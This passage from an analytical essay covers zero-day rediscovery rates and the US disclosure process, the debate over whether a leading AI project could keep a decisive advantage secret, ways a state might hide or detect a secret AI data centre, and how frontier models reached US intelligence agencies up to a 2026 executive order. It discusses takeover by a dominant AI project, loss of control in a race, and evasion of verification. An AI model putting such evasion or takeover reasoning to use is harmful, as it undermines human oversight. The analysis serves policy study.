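At least one seller thought 6.9 years was much too long. Logan Brown, who ran the exploit company Exodus Intelligence, told Motherboard that in his experience the average was closer to one year and the maximum was three (*Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*). BUSBY's records offer some support for his view. It had bought nine of its exploits from outsiders, and those that became public had lasted only about 17 months on average. The sample is small, but exploits on the open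 market may well have shorter lives than those a skilled team finds itself.

*Taking Stock*, a 2017 Harvard study by Herr, Schneier and Morris, used public records instead. When two people report the same flaw to a software maker, the maker's database often marks the later report as a duplicate. The researchers collected 2,679 serious flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, a program that encrypts web traffic. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if a different person or organisation also reported it.

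Their original paper, from July 2017, put the rate at 15% to 20% a year, and many articles still quote that range. It was too high because Google's automatic testing system had filed repeated reports of the same flaws in Chrome, and the researchers had counted some of these as rediscoveries. In October they published a corrected figure of 12.7% overall, with 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. They also withdrew an estimate that rediscovered government secrets might account for up to a third of the zero-days that people detect in use each year, which they had reached by combining their rates with a guess at the size of the NSA's stockpile.

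Even the corrected figure is only roughly a yearly rate. The count runs from the first report of a flaw until the maker publishes a repair, because nobody has much reason to report it after that. For some programs the repair may take only a week, so the count misses later finds. It also misses rediscoveries that were never recorded. Two teams found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014 after it had gone unnoticed for years, but OpenSSL's records credit only one of them, so it does not count as a rediscovery. Rediscoveries also cluster early, with more than 60% of those for Chrome and Android coming within a month of the first report.

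An important bias works in the opposite direction, because these databases include only flaws that somebody has already found and reported. The hardest flaws to find, which an agency would most like to own, are probably missing. Herr and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say how well their rates apply to an agency's stockpile. They mention one direct comparison, a Shadow Brokers release containing five serious flaws, one of which someone else had already found and used. This would be a rate of 20%, but they warn against relying on it because nobody knows what else the NSA held.

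### What the rates imply

If outsiders find a share *r* of an agency's flaws each year, the proportion still secret after *t* years is

$$(1 - r)^t.$$

If outsiders find 5.7% of the flaws each year, they find about a quarter of them in five years, because 0.943^5 is about 0.75. Similarly, the chance that every tool in a collection of *n* tools stays secret for a year is 0.943^*n*.

| Rate and its basis | Found after 5 years | Found after 10 years | Chance that all of ten tools stay secret for a year |
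|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (BUSBY's stockpile, median year) | 25% | 44% | 56% |
| 12.7% (bug reports, corrected average) | 49% | 74% | 26% |
| 15% (bug reports, low end of the July range) | 56% | 80% | 20% |
| 21.9% (bug reports, Android only) | 71% | 92% | 8% |

Half of BUSBY's flaws became public in about five years, which fits the second row much better than the first. The close match is partly luck, because the two studies used such different methods. Still, for flaws that people are looking for, about one in eight is a better guess at the yearly rate than 5.7%, at least for the period before AI systems began searching too. A single exploit therefore has a fair chance of lasting five years, as EternalBlue did, but an agency with ten exploits should expect to lose at least one in most years.

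The table leaves out theft, which does not take tools one at a time. The Shadow Brokers and Schulte each got away with a whole collection. Suppose that outsiders find 5.7% of flaws a year, and that an agency also has one chance in ten each year of losing everything. The chance that a given tool lasts five years then falls from 75% to

$$0.943^5 \times 0.9^5 \approx 44\%.$$

The one-in-ten figure is invented, but the CIA did lose hacking files in April 2016, and the Shadow Brokers began publishing the NSA's hacking tools that summer.

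Both studies also leave out rivals that find a flaw and don't disclose it. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* raises this objection to Ablon and Bogart's work. They measure how often flaws become public, but critics of stockpiling mostly worry about foreign agencies that operate in secret. EpMe, for example, would have counted as secret by Ablon and Bogart's definition in 2015 and 2016, when APT31 already had a copy and was using it.

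### Whether to keep a flaw or report it

An American agency that discovers a software flaw can keep it for spying or report it to the software's maker, who can then fix it for everyone. Officials make this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). In 2014, after the Heartbleed bug became public, the White House cybersecurity coordinator Michael Daniel published a list of the questions they ask. They consider how widely people use the software, how much harm an enemy could do with the flaw, and whether the government would notice someone else using it. They also consider how badly they need the intelligence, whether they could get it another way, and whether they could exploit the flaw briefly before reporting it.

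A charter that the White House published in November 2017 has a board with members from the intelligence, security and economic departments decide whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it secret. Each year, the board reviews the flaws it has kept. Agreements with sellers can limit what the government may disclose. After an outside party got into the San Bernardino iPhone in 2016, the FBI said it could not submit the method for review because it had bought the use of the tool without the technical details. A 2021 Chinese rule, by contrast, requires companies to report flaws to the state.

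The dispute over the VEP is largely about *r*. Ablon and Bogart point out that if outsiders seldom find the same flaws, reporting one gives people only modest protection, because an attacker can usually find another. Trey Herr drew the opposite conclusion from his own, higher figures, telling CyberScoop that agencies should keep fewer flaws or examine each one more strictly.

A simple rule shows how much depends on the number. Let *V* be the value of the intelligence that a flaw yields in a year, and *H* the harm if someone else finds it and uses it. Keeping the flaw for another year makes sense only if

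$$V > rH.$$

At 5.7%, reporting a flaw is the better choice if the possible harm is more than about 17 times the intelligence value. At 12.7%, the threshold falls to eight times. A flaw in software that hospitals, banks and shipping companies all depend on can easily pass either threshold.

The rule still favors secrecy too much because *r* covers only rediscovery. Daniel's list includes the likelihood that someone else will discover the flaw but omits the risk of someone stealing the government's tool, as happened with EternalBlue. If theft were as likely as rediscovery at the 5.7% rate, the threshold would fall from 17 times the intelligence value to about nine times.

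## The argument about AI secrecy, 2014–2025

Writers on AI risk were arguing about secrecy years before intelligence agencies had the leading models. They asked whether the first group to build a very powerful AI could keep it to itself, and for how long. They had no AI cases to study, so they used the atomic bomb, the space race and cryptography as precedents.

### Bostrom's technology races

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at the University of Oxford, started much of this debate with his book *Superintelligence* (2014), about machines far more intelligent than people. He asked whether the first project to build one could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough to dominate the world. That depends on how far behind the nearest rival is and on the speed of the "takeoff", his term for the machine's rise from roughly human ability to far beyond it. To estimate the likely gap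 between rivals, he looked at six technologies that the superpowers raced to build.

| Technology | First | Second | Bostrom's lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 months |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1955 | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 month |
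| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 months |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 months |

Bostrom's table dates the Soviet hydrogen bomb to 1953, but the 36-month lag he gives fits only the two-stage bomb of 1955. He concluded that lags of a few months to a few years are typical. The median lag is 20 months.

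The table is weak evidence about secrecy. Both superpowers had been working on rockets for years, and neither was waiting for the other's secrets before it launched a satellite or an astronaut. The short lags show only that two large programmes finished at about the same time. The table also measures the lag only to the nearest follower. Bostrom's dates for other countries put China 19 years behind the United States with the atomic bomb and North Korea 61. He also chose technologies that the second superpower badly wanted and eventually got, which excludes any secret that lasted.

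Bostrom thought mathematical inventions might be a closer analogy for AI, because they need no new factories. His example was public-key cryptography, where GCHQ led by three to seven years. Large software projects might be a closer analogy still, but their makers release them in instalments, which makes lags hard to measure.

He also doubted that a follower always catches up faster when it is further behind. A racing cyclist who drops too far back loses the shelter of the rider in front. Similarly, a project that is too far behind may not be able to use the leader's latest ideas, because it lacks the systems they were designed for. *Agreements Have a Clock* instead assumes that a wider gap gives the follower more to absorb. Each view is plausible for some sizes of gap. A company a few months behind can copy a new training technique at once, whereas one without enough chips may have no use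 for it.

Even a six-month lag, which would have made little difference to the nuclear arms race, could be decisive if the takeoff sped up towards the end. In Bostrom's example, a project needs nine months to get from human-level AI to the point where the AI does most of the work of improving itself, and three more to reach superintelligence. A rival that starts six months later reaches the self-improvement stage only in month 15, three months after the leader has reached superintelligence.

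### Whether a government would notice and take over

In the same chapter, Bostrom expected governments to try to nationalise any project on their territory that seemed close to a takeoff. He thought a powerful state might try to get hold of a foreign project by spying, bribery, threats or conquest, and might destroy one it could not get.

All this depends on governments noticing in time, and in 2014 intelligence agencies did not seem to be looking very hard. Bostrom thought they would start once respected scientists believed that superintelligence was near, and that following the few best-funded projects would be fairly easy. Most capable researchers leave a trail of papers, degrees and conference talks. A project designed to be secret would be harder to find, since an ordinary software company could serve as a front. He also thought officials might miss the signs, because breakthroughs are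 hard to forecast and bureaucracies can be slow to take a strange idea seriously. Several physicists had to campaign before President Roosevelt looked into the atomic bomb.

Mark Carrigan quoted part of this passage in *Nick Bostrom’s curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI* (2023). Carrigan had a point about nationalisation, since by the end of 2025 the American government had not taken over any leading AI company, although many prominent scientists were by then predicting superintelligence. Bostrom was also wrong about one obstacle to monitoring. He wrote that AI research needs only a personal computer, but training a frontier model turned out to need an enormous data centre, so the leading projects are much easier to identify than he expected.

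Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014) opened an online discussion of the chapter. In that discussion, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said he thought an economically dominant AI company would be much more likely to have its assets confiscated than to get away with seizing other people's. He is probably right if a government decides to act, but it may not. The history of companies and agencies suggests that officials often settle for less than ownership. For example, the NSA got what it wanted from IBM by working with the company.

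### The 2019 debate on LessWrong

LessWrong is an online forum about reasoning and AI. In 2019 its staff took up a question from Ryan Carey, an AI safety researcher, about whether governments or companies had been better at keeping powerful technological secrets. The answer would matter if, for example, an official offered millions for a confidential AI safety research centre whose results might also make AI more powerful. Researchers who wanted those results kept secret should prefer the government only if it guards secrets better than industry does.

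Oliver Habryka, who ran the site, thought that governments probably did, though he would not put his confidence above 80% without better data. He began his argument by distinguishing secrets about one's own plans from secrets about the outside world. An army can hide its real plan among false ones because the enemy cannot independently tell which is real. Lying about nature is harder, since the enemy can test the claim.

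Deception therefore works better when information is harder to check. Habryka imagined a spy plane that can reach 10 kilometres, whose owner also spreads reports of 5, 8 and 15. An enemy that obtains all four figures would struggle to tell which is right. False encryption keys would offer less protection, because an enemy with five possible keys to a file can try each one.

Model weights are much more like the keys than the plane. A thief can run the stolen file and compare its answers with those of the company's public service, so decoys offer little protection. Checking a stolen training method takes more work, because the thief has to train a model with it, though a small one may be enough. Khariton's team, by contrast, could not be certain that the stolen bomb design worked until they detonated a bomb built from it.

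Finally, Habryka argued that governments can imprison people who reveal their secrets, while companies can usually only sue, and a competitor can treat the cost of a lawsuit as a business expense. He acknowledged that companies that depend on one another's products can retaliate by cutting off supplies, and that a government may be reluctant to punish a foreign state for fear of a wider quarrel. But he understated the legal protection companies have. In 2024, American prosecutors charged a Google engineer with stealing the company's AI secrets, and the engineer faced prison.

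Habryka also thought that any group of more than 100 people probably could not keep digital information secret, and that a determined attacker could break into almost any particular machine for less than $10 million. This fits poorly with his conclusion, because every large intelligence agency has far more than 100 people. If he was right about computers, the government's advantages would do little to protect a secret stored in a file, as the CIA discovered when Joshua Schulte copied its hacking tools.

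A second participant gave three reasons for favouring governments. Governments want to protect more kinds of secret, including military ones with no commercial value. Most powerful secret technologies have come from government laboratories or closely supervised contractors. And governments have powers of investigation and force. The second reason may have been fair in 1945 or 1970, but it doesn't apply to AI, where companies develop the best models. It also partly explains why governments have more secrets, which is different from keeping a larger share of them.

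Habryka's colleague Ruby Bloom was left uncertain. Bloom found it hard to think of powerful technological secrets beyond the obvious example of nuclear weapons, especially in industry. Uber had agreed to pay about $245 million to settle a claim over driverless-car technology from Google, but that secret was far less important than a bomb design, so the comparison was unfair to companies. The Manhattan Project had many spies despite its precautions. Bloom also suspected that a lack of money, equipment and skilled people is what usually holds rivals back. The physics of nuclear weapons is widely available, but a country with more expertise will find them much easier to build.

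Bloom's point about skill fits the Soviet uranium shortage and Iran's broken centrifuges. It also suggests that people may credit secrecy for delays that have other causes. For AI, the value of a stolen method depends on whether the rival already has the chips and the engineers. China's leading AI companies have skilled engineers, so a stolen method would save China more time than it would save most countries.

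### Can a lead survive spies?

Daniel Kokotajlo, later a well-known forecaster of AI progress, argued in August 2019 that a single project could keep a decisive lead despite leaks. He started from Christiano's suggestion that AI might change the world as the Industrial Revolution did, but 10 to 100 times faster. Since the Industrial Revolution, he reasoned, a country with a thirty-year technological lead could probably have conquered the rest of the world. At the faster pace, the necessary lead would be between about four months and three years, which technology companies often have.

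Spies were the obvious threat to such a lead. Kokotajlo argued that espionage would not speed up along with the technology, because spies would still be people working in companies and governments. He expected them to steal at about the present rate, while each month of secrecy became more valuable. He noted that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four years after the first American bomb to build its own. He put the chance that one project would be able to gain a decisive advantage at 30% or more.

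His main scenario contained an arithmetic error. In it, spying, sales and leaks cut a one-year lead to six months, which he compared to a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, six months is equivalent to only 5 to 50 years, and it reaches the thirty years he needed only if progress is at least 60 times faster. The Soviet example was also less helpful than it looked, since the Soviets spent much of the four years obtaining uranium and building reactors.

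Kokotajlo found a bigger mistake himself. In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, where DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage, he wrote that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. They are related by

$$\text{lead in years} = \frac{\text{ideas the leader has kept to itself}}{\text{ideas the follower gains per year}}.$$

Suppose a leader has 300 ideas that nobody else has, and its rival gains 100 a year. The lead is three years. If progress everywhere becomes ten times faster, the rival gains 1,000 ideas a year, and the same 300 ideas give a lead of less than four months. The leader would need 3,000 secret ideas to stay three years ahead.

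If every project kept all its ideas to itself, the leader's own discoveries would speed up enough to preserve its lead in time. Kokotajlo compared this to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the gap stays at three seconds. In reality a leader also relies on other people's published work. If it discovers only 10% of its new ideas itself and takes the other 90% from public sources, most of its acceleration comes from ideas its rivals can also use, and its lead in time shrinks. Keeping a three-year lead in those conditions would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years during the twentieth century.

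The correction matters less if little research is published. With 10% of progress private, companies advance almost entirely through public research, but the leading AI companies have since stopped publishing most of their important methods. Kokotajlo also thought that a company responsible for 30% of the relevant research at the start might still get far enough ahead. He still believed that leaks would speed up less than the technology, but was no longer sure that this would be enough to produce such a lead.

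Readers of the original post objected that a project would run short of money if it kept its discoveries secret. One of them replied that the project could sell the results and hide the method, as Google does with its search engine. AI companies now do the same when they sell access to a model. This keeps the weights secret but does not prevent distillation, in which others train their own model on the model's outputs.

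### What secrecy costs the side that keeps it

In his 1989 essay *The Weapon of Openness*, which AI writers later revived, the American physicist Arthur Kantrowitz argued that a country which keeps its technology secret for long enough will fall behind. He conceded that secrecy stops an enemy from copying a design or preparing a defence against it, but said it also prevents outside experts from pointing out mistakes. He worried most about mistakes that powerful people have a stake in. A critic can attack these in a journal when the science is open, but in a secret project whoever has more influence wins the dispute. Over time, he argued, officials learn to use secrecy to hide waste and failure.

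He thought secrecy worked well for a few years, because a country that suddenly imposes it in wartime still has scientists with the habits of open debate. That was how he explained the Manhattan Project's success. He thought the damage came later and was harder for insiders to see.

Kantrowitz found support in an argument against public research on cryptography. Bobby Inman, a former director of the NSA, had opposed such research because it would alert other countries to weaknesses in their codes. Kantrowitz pointed out that this assumed a handful of mathematicians working in the open would find things that foreign governments' secret efforts had missed.

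The record of secret mathematics also gives him some support. GCHQ was much slower than outsiders to turn the public-key principle into a method, and Wiener saw American projects duplicate one another's work because of wartime secrecy. Secrecy did harm in both cases, but neither shows the decline over time that Kantrowitz predicted. The NSA and DARPA had worked in secret for decades by the 1980s without becoming obviously worse at it, and private companies develop most of their products in secret without collapsing. If the harm from secrecy is steady, a government can reasonably accept it for as long as the secret is valuable.

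### The case for a government AI project

The most influential call for secrecy was *Situational Awareness*, which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. He expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do almost any intellectual work people can, by about 2027, and thought American companies were in effect giving it to China.

Aschenbrenner was less concerned about the models of the day. Stealing the weights of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best-known model, would not do China much good. The important secrets were the training methods that companies were working out for later models. He estimated that better algorithms were cutting the computing power needed for a given result by half an order of magnitude a year, or about 3.2 times. Two years of secret progress would therefore be worth

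$$10^{0.5 \times 2} = 10$$

times as much computing power, and four years a hundred times. He guessed that American restrictions on chip exports raised Chinese companies' computing costs about threefold, so a single year of leaked methods would roughly cancel them out.

He predicted that without better security, key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026, but the prediction is hard to verify because a successful theft may leave no sign that outsiders can see. Chinese companies could also have found the same methods independently.

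Aschenbrenner thought the secrets could be protected. Thousands of people had access to them, but perhaps only a few dozen at each company needed to know the details of a given breakthrough. Quantitative trading firms keep their methods secret even though an employee could reveal the most valuable ones in an hour's conversation. He believed AI companies could do the same and hold off ordinary commercial espionage. But one security expert had told him that even after a crash programme, a private company would probably still lose its weights if China made stealing them its first priority, and that only something like a government project could bring the risk below 10%.

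His reasons resemble Habryka's. A government can vet employees, watch them and threaten them with prison. It could put data centres on guarded sites with no outside network connection, and make researchers work in rooms built for handling secrets. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study of model weights, told AI Frontiers in *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* that a Manhattan Project for AI would need the highest of the study's five security levels.

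Government ownership alone would not provide that security. Aschenbrenner's own list of what foreign spies can do includes the theft of 22 million security-clearance files from the American government. The NSA and the CIA both lost their hacking tools, and the CIA's came from one of its most secret units. He acknowledges that the government's record is imperfect, but the case for a takeover depends on the government protecting AI better than it protected software it considered just as sensitive.

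He is more persuasive about how much security slows research. If a country two years ahead slows its own research by 10% to protect it, while its rival continues at full speed, the lead shrinks by a tenth of a year each year and lasts for twenty. That slowdown is worth accepting if the rival could otherwise steal everything at once. But at a 50% slowdown the lead would be gone in four years, so Kantrowitz's question about how much secrecy slows research should be answered before anyone adopts security measures. Individual companies have a further reason to hesitate, since the first to slow down loses customers to the others.

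Aschenbrenner's chapter *IV. The Project* predicts that the American government will run some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) reports a year-long study of how to set one up, based on interviews with more than 100 people, including AI researchers, intelligence professionals, special forces soldiers and former government hackers. It warns that such a project would be hard to establish and secure.

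### Objections to a single project

*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* accepts most of Aschenbrenner's premises, including that AGI is coming and will be essential to military competition, but not his conclusion that the government will therefore take over. That conclusion does not follow, because governments do not own many of the technologies they need for war. If agencies can buy a model, or work with its maker as the NSA did with IBM, they can have the capability without having to run the company.

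In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Katzke and Futerman argue that the usual reasons for racing to build superintelligence are also reasons not to race. Supporters of a race assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. If both assumptions are true, a rival that sees itself losing has a strong reason to attack before the leader finishes. Bostrom had likewise thought that a state might destroy a foreign project that it could not acquire. Katzke and Futerman add that a race makes it more likely that people lose control of the AI, or that whoever controls it escapes democratic limits. Their argument is weaker if AI provides a large but not decisive advantage, since a rival could then lose the race and survive.

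Combining several companies into one project has mixed effects on security. Suppose that three companies know the same important method, and each has a 30% chance of losing it in a given year. The chance that at least one does is

$$1 - 0.7^3 \approx 66\%.$$

Merging the three companies' projects would cut the risk of theft to 30% if the new project were as secure as each company had been. But foreign spies would then concentrate on one target, and a single theft could expose everything the three had learned separately. If the extra attention doubled the risk to 60%, the merger would have gained almost nothing. The figures are invented, but they show why the benefit has to come mostly from better security and only a little from having fewer sites.

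The effect on the race is similarly uncertain. A merger would end the competition between American companies, which might give researchers more time for precautions. It could also convince China that the United States was trying to gain a decisive advantage, and so speed up the competition between the two countries, which worried Aschenbrenner most. He wanted a lead of one or two years because he thought one or two months would leave no time to make the AI safe.

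### Could a state hide an AI project?

A government might try to avoid alarming its rivals by keeping its entire AI project secret. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists how likely secret AI projects are, and how governments might detect them, as open research questions. Most estimates published since then concern how large a hidden project could be.

The supply of chips limits how large a secret AI project could be. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) traces 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace many of the remaining 4.5 million too, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Those chips are unlikely to be in one place, so a million is the most anyone could have hidden rather than an estimate of what they have. The paper considers a facility equivalent to 100,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, difficult to hide, but does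 not rule one out.

Electricity use is harder to disguise. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. At that rate, a million would need 1,300 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. But the reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate electricity in the low hundreds of megawatts, so a state could power 100,000 H100s without connecting them to the public grid.

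Better chips will make hiding easier. Computing per watt improves about 1.6 times a year, so if the trend continues, the power needed for the same work after five years will be

$$\frac{130}{1.6^5} \approx 12 \text{ megawatts}.$$

By one 2023 estimate, the world already had about 500 data centres with a capacity above 10 megawatts. A secret project of that size could look like any of them. But it would no longer be at the frontier if open projects had used the same five years to build much larger facilities.

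Satellites can photograph construction, cooling equipment and power lines. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends using such images alongside other evidence, because companies' announcements are incomplete. Underground sites are harder to identify, since instruments may detect the digging without revealing whether the result is a data centre, a bunker or a railway tunnel. Even for an ordinary data centre, a picture does not show whether the chips are training a secret model or serving customers.

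None of these figures gives a detection time. The number of people who know about the project offers a way to think about one. If each of *n* informed staff has a chance *w* of revealing it in a given year, the time by which exposure becomes as likely as not is about

$$\frac{\ln 2}{nw}.$$

If one informed person in 5,000 talks each year, a project with 1,000 such people has an even chance of staying secret for three and a half years. With 5,000 people, that falls to about eight months. With 50, it rises to almost seventy years, although something else would surely reveal the project before then. The one-in-5,000 rate is a guess, and a government that punishes leakers harshly would keep its secrets longer. The calculation still shows how much a state gains by telling most of its builders and technicians nothing, as the Manhattan Project did.

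A rival might notice that researchers had stopped publishing before it found where a secret AI project was housed, much as Flerov noticed physicists' silence about work related to the atomic bomb. The most capable AI researchers are easy to track, but their silence is now a less reliable clue because so many of them work for companies that keep their methods secret for commercial reasons.

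## How frontier AI models reached intelligence agencies, 2023–2026

While writers on AI debated whether the American government would take over an AI project, its intelligence agencies were buying access to commercial models. At first, the main delay was getting a model approved for secret networks. By 2026, an agency could have a new model within days of its announcement and could lose access to it just as quickly.

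### GPT-4 on top-secret networks

Some agencies used generative AI well before it was famous. *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* (Bajak, 2024) describes a 2019 Defense Intelligence Agency project on the Chinese fentanyl trade. Rhombus Power, a Silicon Valley contractor, used generative AI to summarise evidence for possible prosecutions. The project found twice as many suspect companies as human analysts had found alone. Rhombus was a willing seller, as Keyhole had been. Its data were not secret, so the software did not have to run on a secure network.

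OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public on 14 March 2023. Nearly 14 months later, on 7 May 2024, Microsoft announced that it was offering the model for top-secret networks. Officials still had to accredit it before anyone could use it on classified material. OpenAI says it finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, about 21 months before Microsoft's announcement. Six days after the announcement, OpenAI released a successor, GPT-4o, to the public.

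In the meantime, thousands of analysts across the 18 American intelligence agencies were using Osiris, a CIA chatbot that summarised public and commercially available information and answered questions about it. Osiris ran on several companies' models, but Nand Mulchandani, the CIA's chief technology officer, would not name them, so GPT-4 may have reached the agency's unclassified work long before May 2024. He told Bajak that the CIA was trying all the major models, partly because they kept overtaking one another.

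Officials had reasons to adopt the models slowly. Mulchandani compared them to a "crazy, drunk friend" because they could be insightful but also made things up. John Beieler, who led AI work for the Director of National Intelligence, pointed out that nobody knew how to make a trained model reliably forget a fact, which matters if its training data included private information about Americans. He also did not want to install a model and discover two or three years later that it behaved unexpectedly.

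### What accreditation and a cut-off network involve

Accreditation is a formal decision that a system is secure enough to handle material at a given classification level. The applicant documents how the system works, who can access it and how it logs their activity. Testers look for weaknesses, and a responsible official then accepts the remaining risk or refuses. A major change to the system can require another review, which is awkward for AI because companies replace their models every few months.

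A classified network is cut off from the outside, so someone has to install a copy of the model's weights inside it, on AI chips that the agency or a contractor has already put there. People with security clearances have to run the model, and every update has to be installed the same way.

Agencies must also stop a model from spreading secrets among their own staff, who normally see only what their jobs require. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) gives the example of an analyst who works on Iraq. If her agency had trained a model on all its files, she could ask it for the real names of agents in Asia.

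The usual solution is retrieval-augmented generation, which keeps the files out of the model's weights. When the analyst asks a question, the software searches a library that contains only documents she may see, then passes the relevant extracts to the model along with her question. The model writes an answer from them, and the system often deletes the exchange when she finishes. Because the model's weights don't change, it cannot reveal those documents to the next user.

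Specialist companies build much of this software. One of them, Ask Sage, has subscribers in 27 American government agencies. An agency that wants a new model therefore depends on its own security officials and on several suppliers besides the model's maker.

### Claude on classified networks

Anthropic shortened the wait by using partners that already ran secure systems. In November 2024 it agreed with Amazon Web Services and Palantir, a data-analysis company that works for intelligence agencies, to offer its Claude models to American intelligence and defence agencies. The deal covered Claude 3, which Anthropic had announced about eight months earlier, in March, and Claude 3.5, which followed in June, less than five months before the deal. Until 2026 Claude was one of the few large language models approved for the Pentagon's classified networks, according to German.

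The Pentagon then widened its choice of suppliers in the summer of 2025, signing agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In December it launched GenAI.mil, a service that offers commercial models to the whole department, and more than a million people signed on. In April 2026 the service still handled only unclassified work.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

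Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out early in 2026 while renegotiating their contract. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, which attack targets without a human decision. According to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*, the Pentagon considered these exclusions too vague, and some of its officials concluded that they could not rely on the company in a crisis, which Anthropic denied.

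In February the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" and ordered firms that work with the military to remove Anthropic's software from that work. German describes a ban that covered every federal agency and contractor. By mid-April, according to Axios, the company was barred only from Pentagon contracts and could sell to the rest of the government while its lawsuit continued.

A federal judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action, but the two sides were still in dispute in late August, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. Anthropic's relations with the White House were better. In September it and five other companies signed a voluntary accord on AI safety controls, and on 3 December its representatives met administration officials to set dates for carrying it out, according to CNA's *US administration officials met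 with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

The dispute weakens the access claim less than it first appears to. Anthropic was willing to sell, and its model was already on classified networks. The Pentagon refused to buy after Anthropic ruled out two uses of the model. That punished the company but also deprived the Pentagon of a product its own staff admired. One defence official told Axios that talks had continued only because "these guys are that good".

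### Who got Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company did not release it to the public. Anthropic gave access to about 40 organisations through Project Glasswing, and named only 12 of them.

On 19 April Axios' *Scoop* reported that the NSA was using Mythos. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which was then arguing in court that Anthropic's tools endangered national security. Reuters could not immediately verify the story, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *National Security Agency is using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026), but later reporting supports it. In August the New York Times found that the NSA had obtained exceptions to the ban and was using versions of Mythos experimentally, to test the defences of American military networks and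 to see how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones.

The NSA therefore had the model within 12 days of its announcement. The agency may have had it earlier, since 19 April is only the date of the news story and Anthropic could have granted access before the announcement.

Other agencies wanted Mythos for defence. The Treasury and the Department of Energy, which help protect banks and the power grid, could use it to find where attackers might get in. An administration official told Axios that all the intelligence agencies used Anthropic and that every department except the Pentagon wanted to. Another accused the company of using "fear tactics" to win over officials, but neither doubted that the government should examine the model.

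The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks, power plants and banks, had perhaps the clearest defensive need for Mythos. Later in April it still had no access, Axios reported, although Anthropic had briefed it on what the model could do. The NSA was already using the model, and the Commerce Department's testing centre was reportedly examining it. CISA had lost more than a third of its workforce, and President Trump had proposed cutting its budget by up to $707 million, but it is unclear whether this explains the delay. The access claim thus seems to hold better for a well-funded spy agency than for the government in general.

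### The June 2026 order

The NSA had been preparing to examine AI models since at least 2023, when it set up an AI Security Center. Defense Daily's *NSA Consolidates AI Security Activities To Enhance Focus, Nakasone Says* describes the center as a way to bring together the agency's work on threats to AI. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did the more public testing. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI test their models before release, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. OpenAI had just offered its most advanced models to vetted users at every level of government, ABC 17 News reported.

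On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave the NSA the deciding role. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), allowed officials 60 days to set up a scheme with the following steps:

1. The NSA, CISA and the Treasury develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack, and set a threshold for concern.
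2. A developer can ask whether a model it is building crosses that threshold. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials. A model that crosses it becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose these partners together. They get the model early so that they can repair weaknesses in important systems.

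The order rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence or approval for new models. It also lets the length of access be negotiated, up to the 30-day limit. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a summary by the lobbying firm BGR, a rejected May draft would have allowed 90 days, and some people in the industry had wanted 14.

The NSA can assess a developer's model without the developer's consent, although the developer can refuse to hand the model over. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, complained that the agency would label models using "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". Breaking Defense (2026) also found no way to opt out of the assessment, and the order lets officials decide when to tell a developer its results. Koopman's objection is fair, though the label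 alone does not oblige the developer to do anything.

The order leaves officials and companies to work out what agencies may do with a model during the 30 days. It refers only to "appropriate" rules on confidentiality, intellectual property and use. If the rules allow, an agency could use a model it has for testing to learn a great deal about foreign networks. The order does not require developers to hand over weights, and the government could run its tests through the company's own service.

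### The directive on national security

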